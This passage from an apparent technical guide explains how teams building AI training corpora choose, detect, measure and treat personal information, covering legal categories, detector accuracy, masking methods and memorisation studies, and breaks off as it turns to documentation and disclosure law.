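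Studies look for some categories of personal information largely because they are easy to detect. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten corpora, counted email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses because their formats are fairly standard. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) defends the focus on such strings because they can often identify a person uniquely and because model-based detectors are too slow for pre-training corpora. Speed is the better argument, since a string that identifies someone may do little harm. An IP address in a ten-year-old forum post does far less damage than a named person's psychiatric history, which pattern matching cannot find.

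Even when personal information has a standard format, a pattern for detecting it can match other text. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, leaves phone numbers in place because patterns wrongly matched too many other numbers. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a corpus of text and images, gives a passport pattern that accepts any string of 6 to 15 capital letters or digits, including the word WEDNESDAY.

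The categories of PII masked can also differ between sources within one corpus. SK Telecom masks phone numbers in text it collected itself but leaves public datasets unchanged, on the grounds that their publishers have already dealt with PII. One of these datasets is FineWeb-2, which may still contain phone numbers, so the same number could be masked in one part of the training data and left in another.

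Researchers who test detectors disagree about the categories too. Jha (2026) combined ten datasets in *PIIBench* and had to reduce more than 80 labels to 48 types. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test set, has 51 types. A score for "PII detection" is therefore hard to interpret without the list of categories it covers.

### What the laws list

Legislators classify information as sensitive based on how others could use it against someone, which has little to do with whether pattern matching can detect it. The table compares the corpora above with the categories that receive stricter treatment under the GDPR, Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information and the California Consumer Privacy Act. A "no" means that the law does not single the item out, though it may still be ordinary personal data.

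| Category | GDPR | Japan | California | Corpora searched for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Political opinions | Yes | Yes, as part of "creed" | No | None |
| Trade union membership | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Sexuality | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Olmo 3 |
| Criminal record | Yes, in a separate rule | Yes | No | None |
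| Government identity numbers | No | No | Yes | ROOTS, Olmo 3, Moltbook Files |
| Account logins | No | No | Yes | The Stack, Olmo 3, Moltbook Files |
| Precise location | No | No | Yes | Olmo 3 |
| Email addresses | No | No | No | All except Olmo 3 |

None of the three legal lists includes email addresses, the type of personal information that corpus builders search for most. Race, religion, political opinions, union membership, sexuality and criminal records each appear on at least two of the lists, but no corpus in the table has a category for them. Olmo 3's "biographical" facts may include some of these, but only in the PDFs. A team can therefore mask everything on a typical engineering list and still leave in most of the information that European and Japanese law protects most strictly.

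The laws also reflect local history. Japan's 11 categories include having been a crime victim and "social status", which covers being born outside marriage or into a Buraku community, a group that has long faced discrimination. They leave out sexual orientation, but Minamoto and colleagues found it so often that they added a label for it. A team with a multilingual corpus should therefore combine the lists of the countries where it will release or use the corpus, and ask native speakers what is missing.

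Unlike California, Japan protects personal information even after it has appeared in newspapers or online. In June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI to keep the special categories of personal information out of its training data, and to delete or properly process any that got in.

### Why context matters

How much protection personal information needs depends on whom it is about and where it appears. A private mobile number needs more protection than a company's support line. The name on a research paper shows readers whom to credit, while the same name in a list of patients reveals an illness. A minister's views on immigration are part of the public record, but a nurse who expressed the same views in a private group could lose friends or a job if those views spread.

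Context rarely changes whether something is personal data. A researcher's name, for example, is personal data under the GDPR wherever it appears. But context does affect how much harm the text can do and whether the person expected strangers to read it, and the decision to remove personal data should depend on both.

The StarCoder team paid 1,399 people to mark personal information in 12,000 code files and to note whether each name, username or email address was in a licence header or was only a placeholder. Of the 5,900 names they marked, 3,105 were in licence headers, where programmers usually put them to get credit. Masking those names protects almost nobody and can remove the copyright notice that an MIT licence requires people to keep. But the team's detection model was poor at telling these cases apart, so they dropped the distinction when training the final version.

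*PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for detecting fraudulent websites, used a small language model to judge whether names in web addresses belonged to public figures, and removed the page if a name did not. It kept phone numbers and email addresses on legitimate sites because removing only the private ones would have required telling them apart from customer service lines.

Olmo 3 filters PDFs by whether the type of document is "intended for public dissemination". A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but only the paper passes. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs and left 148 million.

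This rule works well for PDFs, because private ones have often ended up online by mistake. It is much less useful for ordinary web pages, nearly all of which are meant for the public. The canal forum post would pass, although the woman whose number it contains never agreed to have her number published. Better questions for web text are who disclosed the information and whether it concerns the person's public role. A politician's speeches pass both tests, but her medical history and her children's school do not.

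### How harmless details identify someone

Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026), in *LeakageBench*, sort the personal information in business documents into three groups:

- **Direct identifiers**, such as names, addresses and phone numbers.
- **Linkage keys**, such as policy, customer and case numbers. They look meaningless, but anyone with access to the right records can use them to find the person.
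- **Contextual identifiers**, such as dates, places and organisations, which become risky in combination with other details.

In the 500 pages studied by Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, 7,400 of the 11,954 marked items were contextual, though most of those came from advertising invoices full of dates and company names. They do not claim that each contextual item is personal data by itself. Under the GDPR, the test is whether someone could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, including by combining sources.

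Very few details may be enough to identify a person. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postcode, birth date and sex. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%.

In a town of 20,000 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,000 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so roughly 71% of residents would have a combination that nobody else in town shares. If a document gives only the year of birth and sex, each combination fits about 125 people. Replacing full birth dates with years therefore removes much of the risk and keeps the information about age.

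Free text is harder to protect this way, because any detail can be revealing, even the position of a mooring. A practical substitute is flagging documents that contain several kinds of detail about the same person, such as a name, an employer and an illness. Larson and Leach (2026) used similar reasoning when they audited scanned documents in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They marked birth dates and social security numbers but not names, since a name becomes a risk when it appears with one of those. Linking the details is difficult, though. Minamoto and colleagues point out that the name and the sensitive fact are often far apart in a text, and that a detector has to work out whether they concern the same person.

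### A rule for setting priorities

No team can search equally well for every category, so it has to weigh the harm an item could do, how often it probably occurs and how easily a program can find it. Harm should count most:

1. Search the whole corpus for items that can do serious harm by themselves and have a distinctive format, however rare they are.
2. Then search for common items that do moderate harm and have a recognisable format.
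3. For serious harm with no fixed format, identify the sources or document types most likely to contain it. Examine those closely or leave them out.
4. Put low-harm items last, and record any category that nobody searched for.

The order of categories within each step depends on how often each one appears, which a team can estimate by reading a random sample. But a sample can't rule out rare items. If 500 sampled pages contain no bank details, as many as 0.6% of all pages could still contain them, or six million pages in a corpus of a billion.

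A format is distinctive only if few other strings share it. Suppose a billion pages contain 1,000 real passport numbers, and a pattern wrongly matches one page in a thousand. The search would return about a million false matches, or 1,000 for each real number. Searching for such numbers only near the word "passport" or its translations would be better.

The same rule produces different lists for different corpora:

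| Step | Web crawl | Code corpus | Company staff files, 1950–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card and identity numbers, access keys | Access keys, passwords in standard settings | Identity numbers |
| 2 | Email addresses, private phone numbers | Email addresses, usernames, IP addresses, names outside licence headers | Full birth dates, home addresses |
| 3 | Patient forums, court-record sites, school pages | Database copies with real customers' details | Medical, disciplinary and family records |
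| 4 | IP addresses | Names in licence headers | Business addresses and phone numbers |

#### A web crawl

The Moltbook corpus shows why frequency shouldn't be the first criterion for choosing which categories to detect. Its makers masked 13,373 items, of which 7,203 were cryptocurrency addresses and only seven were seed phrases, the strings of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. Exposing a seed phrase does more harm because anyone who has it can empty the wallet, while an address mainly lets people send money to the wallet and see its transactions. Searching for card and bank account numbers was also worthwhile, even though it matched only two of each, because the software already had detectors for both.

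Ordinary crawls can contain serious items, such as the passports Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool. Health, crime and other sensitive facts need the approach in step 3. Minamoto and colleagues' filters found such information about named people in 1,216 of 2.61 million Japanese web texts, most of it about illness, disability or crime. That is probably an undercount, since they looked only at texts with names and kept only those that two small models both flagged. At such low rates, starting with patient forums and court-record sites is more practical than having a large model read every page.

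#### A code corpus

In code, access keys and passwords are the first priority for detection because a stranger can use them immediately. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), from the project behind StarCoder, describes the risk that a model will reproduce a password together with the matching email address. Keys and passwords are still rare, making up 906 of the 22,950 items that StarCoder's annotators marked, even though the team had chosen more than half of the files because they seemed likely to contain rare types of personal information.

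The categories that need detection can also vary within one corpus. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports a search for six types in source code and programmers' discussions, three in documentation (names, keys and email addresses), and only email addresses in research papers. The narrower search is sensible for papers, whose authors want readers to know their names. Test data needs closer checking, because programmers sometimes copy real customer records into it.

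#### A twentieth-century archive

A list of categories designed for web text would miss most of the personal information that matters in an archive of staff files from the 1960s, which has no IP addresses or cloud passwords. Larson and Leach counted 12,800 birth dates and 2,342 social security numbers in 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco-industry archives, and Dolma's list includes neither category.

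The age of a record reduces some risks more than others. A home phone number from 1965 probably belongs to somebody else by now, but a birth date never changes and an American usually keeps the same Social Security number for life. People named in old records may also still be alive, since a clerk who was 25 in 1975 would be 76 today.

The type of archive matters as much as its date. In a hospital's files, nearly every page links a name to an illness, so finding and removing identity numbers would reduce the risk only slightly. The team would have to decide whether to use the patient records at all before choosing a detector.

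## Finding and treating personal information at corpus scale

Once a team has a list of categories, it needs software to find them and a rule for what to do with each match. Detectors do much better on benchmarks than on real corpora, partly because most real documents contain nothing to find.

### Why most alarms can be false

Recall is the share of the real items that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its matches that are real.

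recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Many papers combine precision P and recall R into an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

Suppose 1% of a million documents contain PII, and a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 2% of the clean documents. It finds 9,000 of the 10,000 documents with PII and misses 1,000. It also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 clean ones. Precision is 9,000 / 28,800, or about 31%, so more than two thirds of the flagged documents are clean.

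| Documents with PII | False-alarm rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 450 | 50 | 19,990 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 450 | 50 | 1,000 | 31% |

The 0.05% rows are close to the rate at which Minamoto and colleagues found sensitive facts in Japanese web text. Precision on a benchmark in which nearly every document contains PII is a poor guide to how a detector will perform on such a corpus, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary text is a better one.

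### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the shape of an item, such as a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Patterns are fast enough for any corpus, and some items also have a built-in arithmetic test. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, makes the whole number pass the Luhn check. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, use 4111 1111 1111 1111 as an example card number. The check works as follows:

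1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. Here that turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. There are none here.
3. Add everything up. The doubled digits give 8 + 14 = 22 and the other eight digits give 8, for a total of 30.
4. Accept the number if the total divides by 10, which 30 does.

By contrast, 1234 5678 9012 3456 gives 64 and fails. The check rejects nine in ten random strings of digits, but passing it doesn't show what a number is for, since an order number can pass by chance.

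Phone numbers and US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so patterns for them are much less reliable. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* tested improved patterns on the Pile, with extra rules that reject invalid area codes and numbers near words such as "ISBN". Its researchers checked a sample of 250 matches of each type by hand and estimated how many of all the matches were real:

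| Type | Matches in the Pile | Estimated real items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* found that the older patterns it compared had almost no precision on phone numbers. One false match was 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of computer integer can hold, which starts with the area code for Dallas. According to the paper, Dolma's builders used those older patterns, so much of what they masked as phone numbers was probably something else. The study didn't measure recall, which would have required reading text that no pattern had matched.

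Stricter search patterns produce fewer false positives but miss more personal information. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) describes a search that accepted only phone numbers with an international prefix, which substantially reduced false positives. In the Pile, though, numbers with +1 were no more reliable than the others. Such a search would also miss the mobile number on the canal forum, because few people include a country code when writing to their neighbours.

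### Named-entity recognition

Names have no fixed format, so finding them requires a model that uses the surrounding words. Named-entity recognition labels words as names of people, places or organisations. It can find names that were absent from its training data, but it doesn't distinguish a private person from a government minister.

Presidio, a free toolkit that Microsoft developed, combines this method with patterns and nearby context words. Gienapp and colleagues used it with their own patterns to clean the German Commons. How well it works depends heavily on the type of information. In a test by Larson and Leach, Presidio identified 97% of the scanned documents that contained a Social Security number, compared with 93% for Google's commercial service, 77% for Amazon's and 70% for Microsoft Azure's. On the multilingual test set *REDACT*, it found only 7% of the most sensitive items,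 which include health, religion and birth dates. It found 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples in which people or other models have marked the personal information. One of the best-known open classifiers is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. It reads the text in one pass and scores every token against 33 labels. One label is for tokens that aren't personal information, and the rest mark the beginning, middle, end or whole of an item in eight categories. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, which prevents errors such as marking the end of an address before its beginning.

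*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter reached 94% precision and 98% recall, counted by token, on a synthetic multilingual benchmark. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports much worse results on other material, with 32% precision and 82% recall on synthetic medical questions, and 64% precision and 49% recall on English financial documents.

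Some of that gap comes from different definitions of PII. The medical benchmark counts only information about the person asking, so a correctly detected doctor's name counts as a false alarm. After de Bourcy and colleagues trained the filter on a tenth of that benchmark's training examples, its F1 score rose from 0.545 to 0.962. Uppala found that an older multilingual model outperformed the original filter after being trained on about 500 labelled examples of general English text, or 1,000 medical ones. A team may therefore gain more from labelling a few hundred of its own documents than from choosing a better detector.

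The filter also relies on clues that come before an item. In simple English test sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when the clue came before the number, 57% when it came after and 32% when there was no clue.

Hsu and Berlin trained a much smaller detector, with 141 million parameters, for 12 types of identifier. They adjusted each detector to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, separately for each type, and then measured recall on a standard benchmark. They scored the results twice, with the benchmark's original labels and with their own:

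| Identifier | Hsu and Berlin, own labels | Best rival, own labels | Hsu and Berlin, original labels | Best rival, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 98% | 69% | 96% | 57% |
| Passport number | 97% | 83% | 74% | 20% |
| Phone number | 90% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Social Security number | 92% | 49% | 24% | 13% |
| Tax number | 85% | 64% | 39% | 24% |

The original labels mark "YV9022888" as a passport number, although nothing else in the sentence suggests a passport. Hsu and Berlin removed many such labels, which made the test easier for a detector trained on the same rules. Two language models that reviewed a sample of the disputed cases agreed with the removals only about 70% of the time. The detector's true recall on Social Security numbers is therefore probably well below 92%, though it still outperforms the other detectors under both sets of labels.

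Hsu and Berlin had not released their detector as of their October 2026 paper, and no open detector leads on every test. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a small open model trained to find 42 types of personal information. The model had the best F1 score of five detectors, including Privacy Filter, on the benchmark of medical and legal questions. But under Hsu and Berlin's limit on false alarms, it found only 57% of card numbers, measured against Hsu and Berlin's labels.

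Speed also matters at this scale. On one graphics processor, Hsu and Berlin's detector handled about 60 chatbot conversations a second and Privacy Filter about six. At those rates, a billion texts of similar length would take Hsu and Berlin's detector 194 days on one processor and Privacy Filter more than five years. A team can divide the work among many processors, but many corpus builders still rely only on pattern matching, including the builders of FinePDFs, a corpus of 475 million PDFs that *EngGPT2* describes.

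### Language models as judges

A general language model can use a written definition to check a document for personal information. This is the most promising method for facts with no fixed format, because the model can, for example, link a mention of "his depression" in the fourth paragraph to the man named in the first.

Two general language models did best in *REDACT*'s comparison, which counted an item as found if the detector marked any part of it with the right type.

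| Detector | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER (an earlier relative of GLiNER2-PII) | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

The test documents are synthetic and may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than people do online, so recall on real text could be lower. Newer models would probably score higher.

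The main drawback of using a language model is the computing time it takes. To save time, Olmo 3 used a model with 12 billion parameters to read only the first page of each PDF. That is enough to recognise a bank statement, but it would miss a list of patients in the appendix of a report. Sending documents to an outside company's model also discloses the personal information to that company, so a model that runs on the team's own machines is safer.

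### Other languages, scans and images

Detectors usually work best in English and other widely used European languages. Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 97% of undisputed card, tax and Social Security numbers in six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. In tests with a clue before each item, Privacy Filter had 96% recall in English and 72% to 82% in 11 other languages.

Uppala reports a far worse result for names, with an F1 score of 0.40 in English and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The test used encyclopaedic text, and the filter's designers meant it to ignore public figures, so both scores understate how well it finds private people. The difference between the languages is more worrying. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss names that were rare in its training data, so people from smaller language communities are more likely to remain exposed after cleaning.

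OCR errors can also cause detectors to miss personal information. The Luhn check catches any single-digit error, so if OCR misreads one digit of a real card number, a filter that requires a valid checksum will discard the match and leave the other 15 digits in the corpus. Hsu and Berlin avoid this by flagging anything that the text presents as a card number and leaving the checksum for later. Privacy Filter's recall fell to 63% on items with irregular spacing, which is common in scanned text. A team should therefore test its detector on its own OCR output.

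Text detectors can't read a photographed passport until OCR has extracted the words, and they can't detect faces. The CommonPool audit showed that face detectors miss some faces too. For its test of AI agents that edit Word documents, *WordInferBench* (2026) used a language model to check each page for photographs of faces and dropped every document that had one. This stricter approach is practical for a small test set but would remove many ordinary news pages from a web corpus.

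### Staged filtering and sampling audits

Running detectors in stages reduces false alarms and computation. In the worked example, the first detector flags 28,800 documents, or 2.9% of the corpus. Suppose a slower model then checks only those documents, keeping 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 8,550 real cases and 990 false alarms, so precision rises from 31% to 90%.

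Overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5% because the second model rejects some real cases and does not receive the 1,000 that the first one missed. The first stage should therefore flag text broadly, even if most of its matches are wrong.

A sampling audit then estimates the remaining errors. A small sample is enough to check precision. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen flagged documents and find that 31% contain PII, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Recall is much harder to check because only about one in 970 of the 971,200 documents that the first detector did not flag contains PII. A reviewer would have to read roughly 9,700 of them to find ten misses.

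A team can narrow the search for personal information its detector missed by reading documents that scored just below the threshold, or documents where two unrelated detectors disagree. It can also plant invented phone numbers in copies of real documents and count how many the detector finds. These methods do not give a true recall rate for the whole corpus, but they show which kinds of item the detector misses. The reviewers should be few and trusted, because the audit exposes personal information to everyone who takes part.

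### The Japanese study of sensitive information

Minamoto and colleagues tried to build a detector for the information that Japanese law protects most strictly. Acquiring such data normally requires each person's consent, so there was no public dataset to train on. The team relied on an exemption for academic research by academic institutions, so a company could not simply copy the approach. The researchers also ran every model on their own machines and kept the collected data private.

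They built the training data in four steps:

1. A name detector reduced 2.61 million web texts to 1.06 million that mentioned a person.
2. Two small language models looked for sensitive information in those texts. One flagged 9,220 texts and the other 72,262, with precision of 32% and 11% in samples of 100.
3. The team kept the 2,373 texts that both models had flagged, if the second was at least 80% confident. Precision rose to 55%.
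4. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed those texts and, after some manual corrections, 1,216 remained.

Only medical history, disability and crime had enough examples for training, 954 in all. Two people checked the labels on these examples and judged 90% of them correct. The team added 8,586 texts that both small models had classified as clean, then trained several classifiers.

In cross-validation, where the team repeatedly held back part of the labelled data for testing, ModernBERT, a modern text classifier, scored above 95% on both precision and recall. The team then applied the models to the 1.06 million texts with names, leaving out those already in the dataset, and two annotators read 50 flagged texts per category for each model. The averages were much lower:

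| Model | Sensitive information about a person | Related topic only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on word counts | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| ModernBERT | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 21% | 10% |

The classifiers had mostly learned to recognise topics. They could find a page about cancer but often couldn't distinguish a description of a named patient's illness from a description of a hospital's services. The clean training examples may have been too easy, since two models had already given them the same label. A tenth of the training texts were sensitive, a far higher share than on the web.

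The manual check excluded texts the team had already collected, so every sensitive text in it was new. This confirms that 1,216 is an undercount.

Minamoto and colleagues suggest using the fast classifier to find the topic and a stronger model to decide whether the text concerns an identifiable person. The speeds support this, since the decision trees could screen the full corpus of 184 million texts in a day on eight ordinary processor cores, while ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight graphics processors. The weak point is recall, because the 81% reported for the decision trees comes only from cross-validation, and the training data covers only people whose names appear in the text.

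### A litigation archive reused as a benchmark

The RVL-CDIP audit relied on people instead. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers have used since 2015 to test document classifiers. The pages come from about seven million documents that litigation forced US tobacco companies to make public, and nobody had selected them with machine learning in mind. They include CVs, employment forms and photographed driving licences.

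Larson and Leach found that 15,956 pages (4.0%) contained sensitive personal data, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. They first tried the four automatic detectors described earlier, but seven of the 11 types of information they wanted to find had no detector, and the address detectors couldn't distinguish home addresses from office addresses. So nine people annotated the pages by hand. Two annotators read about half the collection, and one expert read the rest alone and may have missed some items. The team did not use crowd workers, because that would have shown the data to many more people.

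They then replaced most of the sensitive items with invented ones. For each item, their software:

1. measured the typeface, size, stroke weight and slant of the original;
2. erased it and filled the gap with matching paper texture;
3. wrote in a made-up value of the same type and format;
4. added scanning noise so that the new text didn't stand out.

This covered 96% of the marked regions. The software left most of the rest blank because entries such as health status have no standard format.

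To see whether this damaged the data, the team ran an image classifier on the original and altered versions of 445 CVs. The classifier assigned every altered page to the same category as the original. Using black or white boxes instead didn't change any category either, and the classifier's average change in confidence was slightly smaller with white boxes (0.0022) than with synthetic text (0.0024).

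The test is good evidence that classifying pages doesn't require the real Social Security numbers. It doesn't show that synthetic text is better than a white box for that purpose, or how either would affect a language model trained on the words. Larson and Leach prefer synthetic text because other researchers use such pages to test question answering, and a question about a birth date can't be answered if a box covers the date.

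### What to do with each match

The canal forum example shows how the usual treatments differ. Suppose the post says, "The retired woman two moorings down has spare parts; ring her on 07700 900123."

| Treatment | Result | Privacy gain | Damage to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "ring her on" | Removes the number | Leaves broken sentences |
| Masking | "ring her on PHONE" | Removes the number, but any that the detector missed stand out as real | Small, though a model may learn to write "PHONE" |
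| Consistent pseudonym | "ring her on PHONE-17", with the same label wherever the number recurs | Weaker, because facts about one person stay linked | Small; readers can still follow who is who |
| Synthetic replacement | "ring her on 07700 900846" | Removes the number and makes missed ones harder to recognise | Reads naturally but adds false facts |
| Dropping the document | Nothing remains | Strongest, because it also removes what the detector missed | Loses the stove advice too |

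The first four still leave in the retirement and the mooring.

For ordinary web text, masking is usually a sensible default. Consistent pseudonyms suit court records and conversations, where readers need to tell people apart and a single "PERSON" label would make, for example, the victim indistinguishable from the accused. Teams using pseudonyms should assign new ones in each document and destroy the table linking them to real names. Otherwise, anyone could use the pseudonyms to collect all the information in the corpus about one person.

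Synthetic replacement suits forms and scans, but an invented value can belong to a real person. Larson and Leach generated Social Security numbers in the format the US government issues. About half of all valid numbers are already assigned, so many of the replacements probably match a real person's number, although nothing else on the page concerns that person. Values that are never assigned to anyone are safer, such as Social Security numbers beginning with 000 or the British phone numbers reserved for television drama. Both phone numbers in the table come from that reserved set.

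Dropping the document makes sense when most of its content is private, as with a bank statement or a patient file. But at a false-alarm rate of 2%, dropping every flagged document would remove 19,800 clean documents in the worked example.

### How removal changes what a model memorises

*Personal Information Parroting* measured how often models reproduce personal information by giving Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, the text that came before 483 real items. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7%. The largest reproduced about 20% of email addresses but only 3% to 5% of phone numbers. The test favours the attacker because it supplies the preceding text, which a real attacker would have to know.

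*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the risk to one person also depends on which other people's data is in the corpus. The researchers inserted real email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text, as an outsider could, and counted the training addresses in its output.

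**Later training exposed earlier addresses.** Some addresses did not appear in the model's output soon after it trained on them, but appeared after it trained on other text. These made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses in some settings. Text that shared a name with the address usually triggered this. When such text was removed and the training repeated, all but 10 of 177 addresses stopped appearing.

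**Adding addresses to the training data made existing ones more likely to appear.** The team trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Every model was trained on the first tenth of the addresses, and these were up to about 7.5 times as likely to appear when the other nine tenths were included.

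**Removing addresses exposed others.** The team deleted every address they had extracted, retrained from the original model and used the same snippets again. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did, and it took four rounds to reach a point where no new ones appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained on unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses had been nearly memorised from the start.

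The models were small and fine-tuned on text with an unusually high density of email addresses, so the effects may not be the same size in a large training run. Borkar and colleagues also studied only email addresses, not other personal information. But their results are a good reason to repeat extraction tests after every retraining and to include data from earlier training stages in those tests. Deleting only the addresses that have already been extracted may make others extractable.

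The results also make imperfect filtering look more worthwhile. A filter with 90% recall leaves a tenth of the addresses in the corpus, and in the experiment, such a tenth was far harder to extract when the other nine tenths were absent. Removing most of a category therefore probably gives some protection to people whose details the filter misses. The benefit may be smaller for people whose details are often missed, because a real filter's misses aren't random.

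## Recording the status of a corpus and deciding whether to reuse it

A team that has traced the licences in its corpus and measured its detector's errors needs to write the results down. Otherwise, the next team will have to repeat the work or guess.

### What to record

A record needs an entry for each source. The team should store details that vary between documents, such as the address and the date of capture, with each document. It can usually record the rest once for the whole source.

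| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Origin | The page address, catalogue number or dataset version behind the copy |
| Date collected | The day someone copied the original, and the day the team downloaded that copy |
| Declared licence | The exact label, and whether it covers the collection or the documents |
| Who declared it | The rights holder, a compiler, an uploader or a third-party index |
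| Evidence | A dated copy of the licence page, notice or catalogue entry |
| Access terms | Any contract the team accepted to get the copy |
| Jurisdiction | The countries of copying, training and release, and any exception that applies there |
| PII categories | Everything the team searched for |
| Method | The detector, its version and its settings |
| Measured error | Precision and recall, with sample sizes |
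| Treatment | What the team masked, replaced or dropped |

The team should record its own conclusion about the licence next to the declared licence, so that a later reviewer who disagrees with the conclusion can still see the original label.

Recorded access terms need a date because they can change quickly. In the summer of 2026, the server for the Polish National Library's digital collection refused requests for the text, so Kocur left the collection out of Wieszcz-XIX. By November, anyone could download the text of the collection's public-domain items without logging in.

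Kocur also published a manifest, a list of every file in the corpus as it stood on 3 August 2026. Others can use it to reproduce the later steps, such as the removal of duplicates. But the list records the files after a cleaning pass had cut the boilerplate that scanning services put at the front of a file. Such boilerplate can include terms of use, so a team should save it before cleaning the text.

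### Why "unknown" and "not checked" are different

An empty field can mean that nobody looked, or that somebody looked and found no answer. In the 2023 audit of licence labels, every dataset with a blank licence field on Hugging Face should have been marked "not checked" until the annotators searched for its licence. They found a licence elsewhere for more than two thirds of these datasets, and only the rest became "unknown". Searching for the licence of an unchecked dataset was therefore well worth the effort, but a second search for the unknown ones would probably achieve little.

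Confusing "not checked" with "none found" is more dangerous for personal information than for licences, because readers tend to assume that an empty field means the corpus contains none. Readers who see "Passport numbers: not checked" know that the corpus may contain some. An entry of "none found" needs the search method and its measured error beside it.

A third value, "not applicable", covers cases such as a treatment field for a source with nothing to treat. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) similarly recommends that companies publishing summaries of their training data state explicitly when information is missing or a field does not apply.

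### Comparing the formats

Several standard formats for describing datasets already exist. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions that a dataset's compilers answer in prose. Croissant is a machine-readable format from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, which lists the components of a software product with their licences and origins. Both can now describe datasets too.

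| Format | Licence fields | Personal-data fields |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Licence or terms of use; restrictions imposed by third parties | Whether people can be identified; sensitive content; consent |
| Hugging Face dataset card | A licence tag, with a name and link for custom terms | One free-text subsection |
| Croissant | A licence for the dataset | An optional extension with a field for sensitive information |
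| SPDX 3.0 | Declared licence and concluded licence, separately | Whether sensitive personal information is present; anonymisation method |
| CycloneDX | Licences marked as declared or concluded, with supporting evidence | A free-text list of sensitive data |

SPDX and CycloneDX handle licences best because they separate what a publisher declared from what a reviewer concluded. But SPDX's NOASSERTION value covers both a failed attempt to determine the licence and no attempt at all. A team that uses it should add a comment saying which applies.

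None of the five has a dedicated field for a detector's precision and recall. A datasheet can report them in its prose answers, but software can't easily compare prose across hundreds of sources.

Croissant has the clearest evidence of wide adoption. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML automatically generate Croissant files for hundreds of thousands of datasets, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference made the format compulsory for new dataset papers in 2025. Wide adoption does not ensure good records, though, because Hugging Face takes the licence from the uploader's dataset card, and about three quarters of datasets there had no recognisable licence tag.

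There is less evidence about how often publishers use the two bill-of-materials formats for datasets. Jewitt and colleagues discuss both but do not count their use. They point out that these formats depend on licence information being present and reliable, which their audit found was rarely the case.

For most teams, the practical choice is a dataset card for human readers and a separate table with the fields listed above. Croissant then adds almost no work because the hosting site generates it. A bill of materials is worth the extra work when customers already ask for one with their software.

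### What disclosure law requires

The EU and California now require many model developers to publish information about their training data. Neither law requires this of someone who only publishes a corpus, so a team that downloads one can't rely on either law for the records it needs.

#### The EU's public summary

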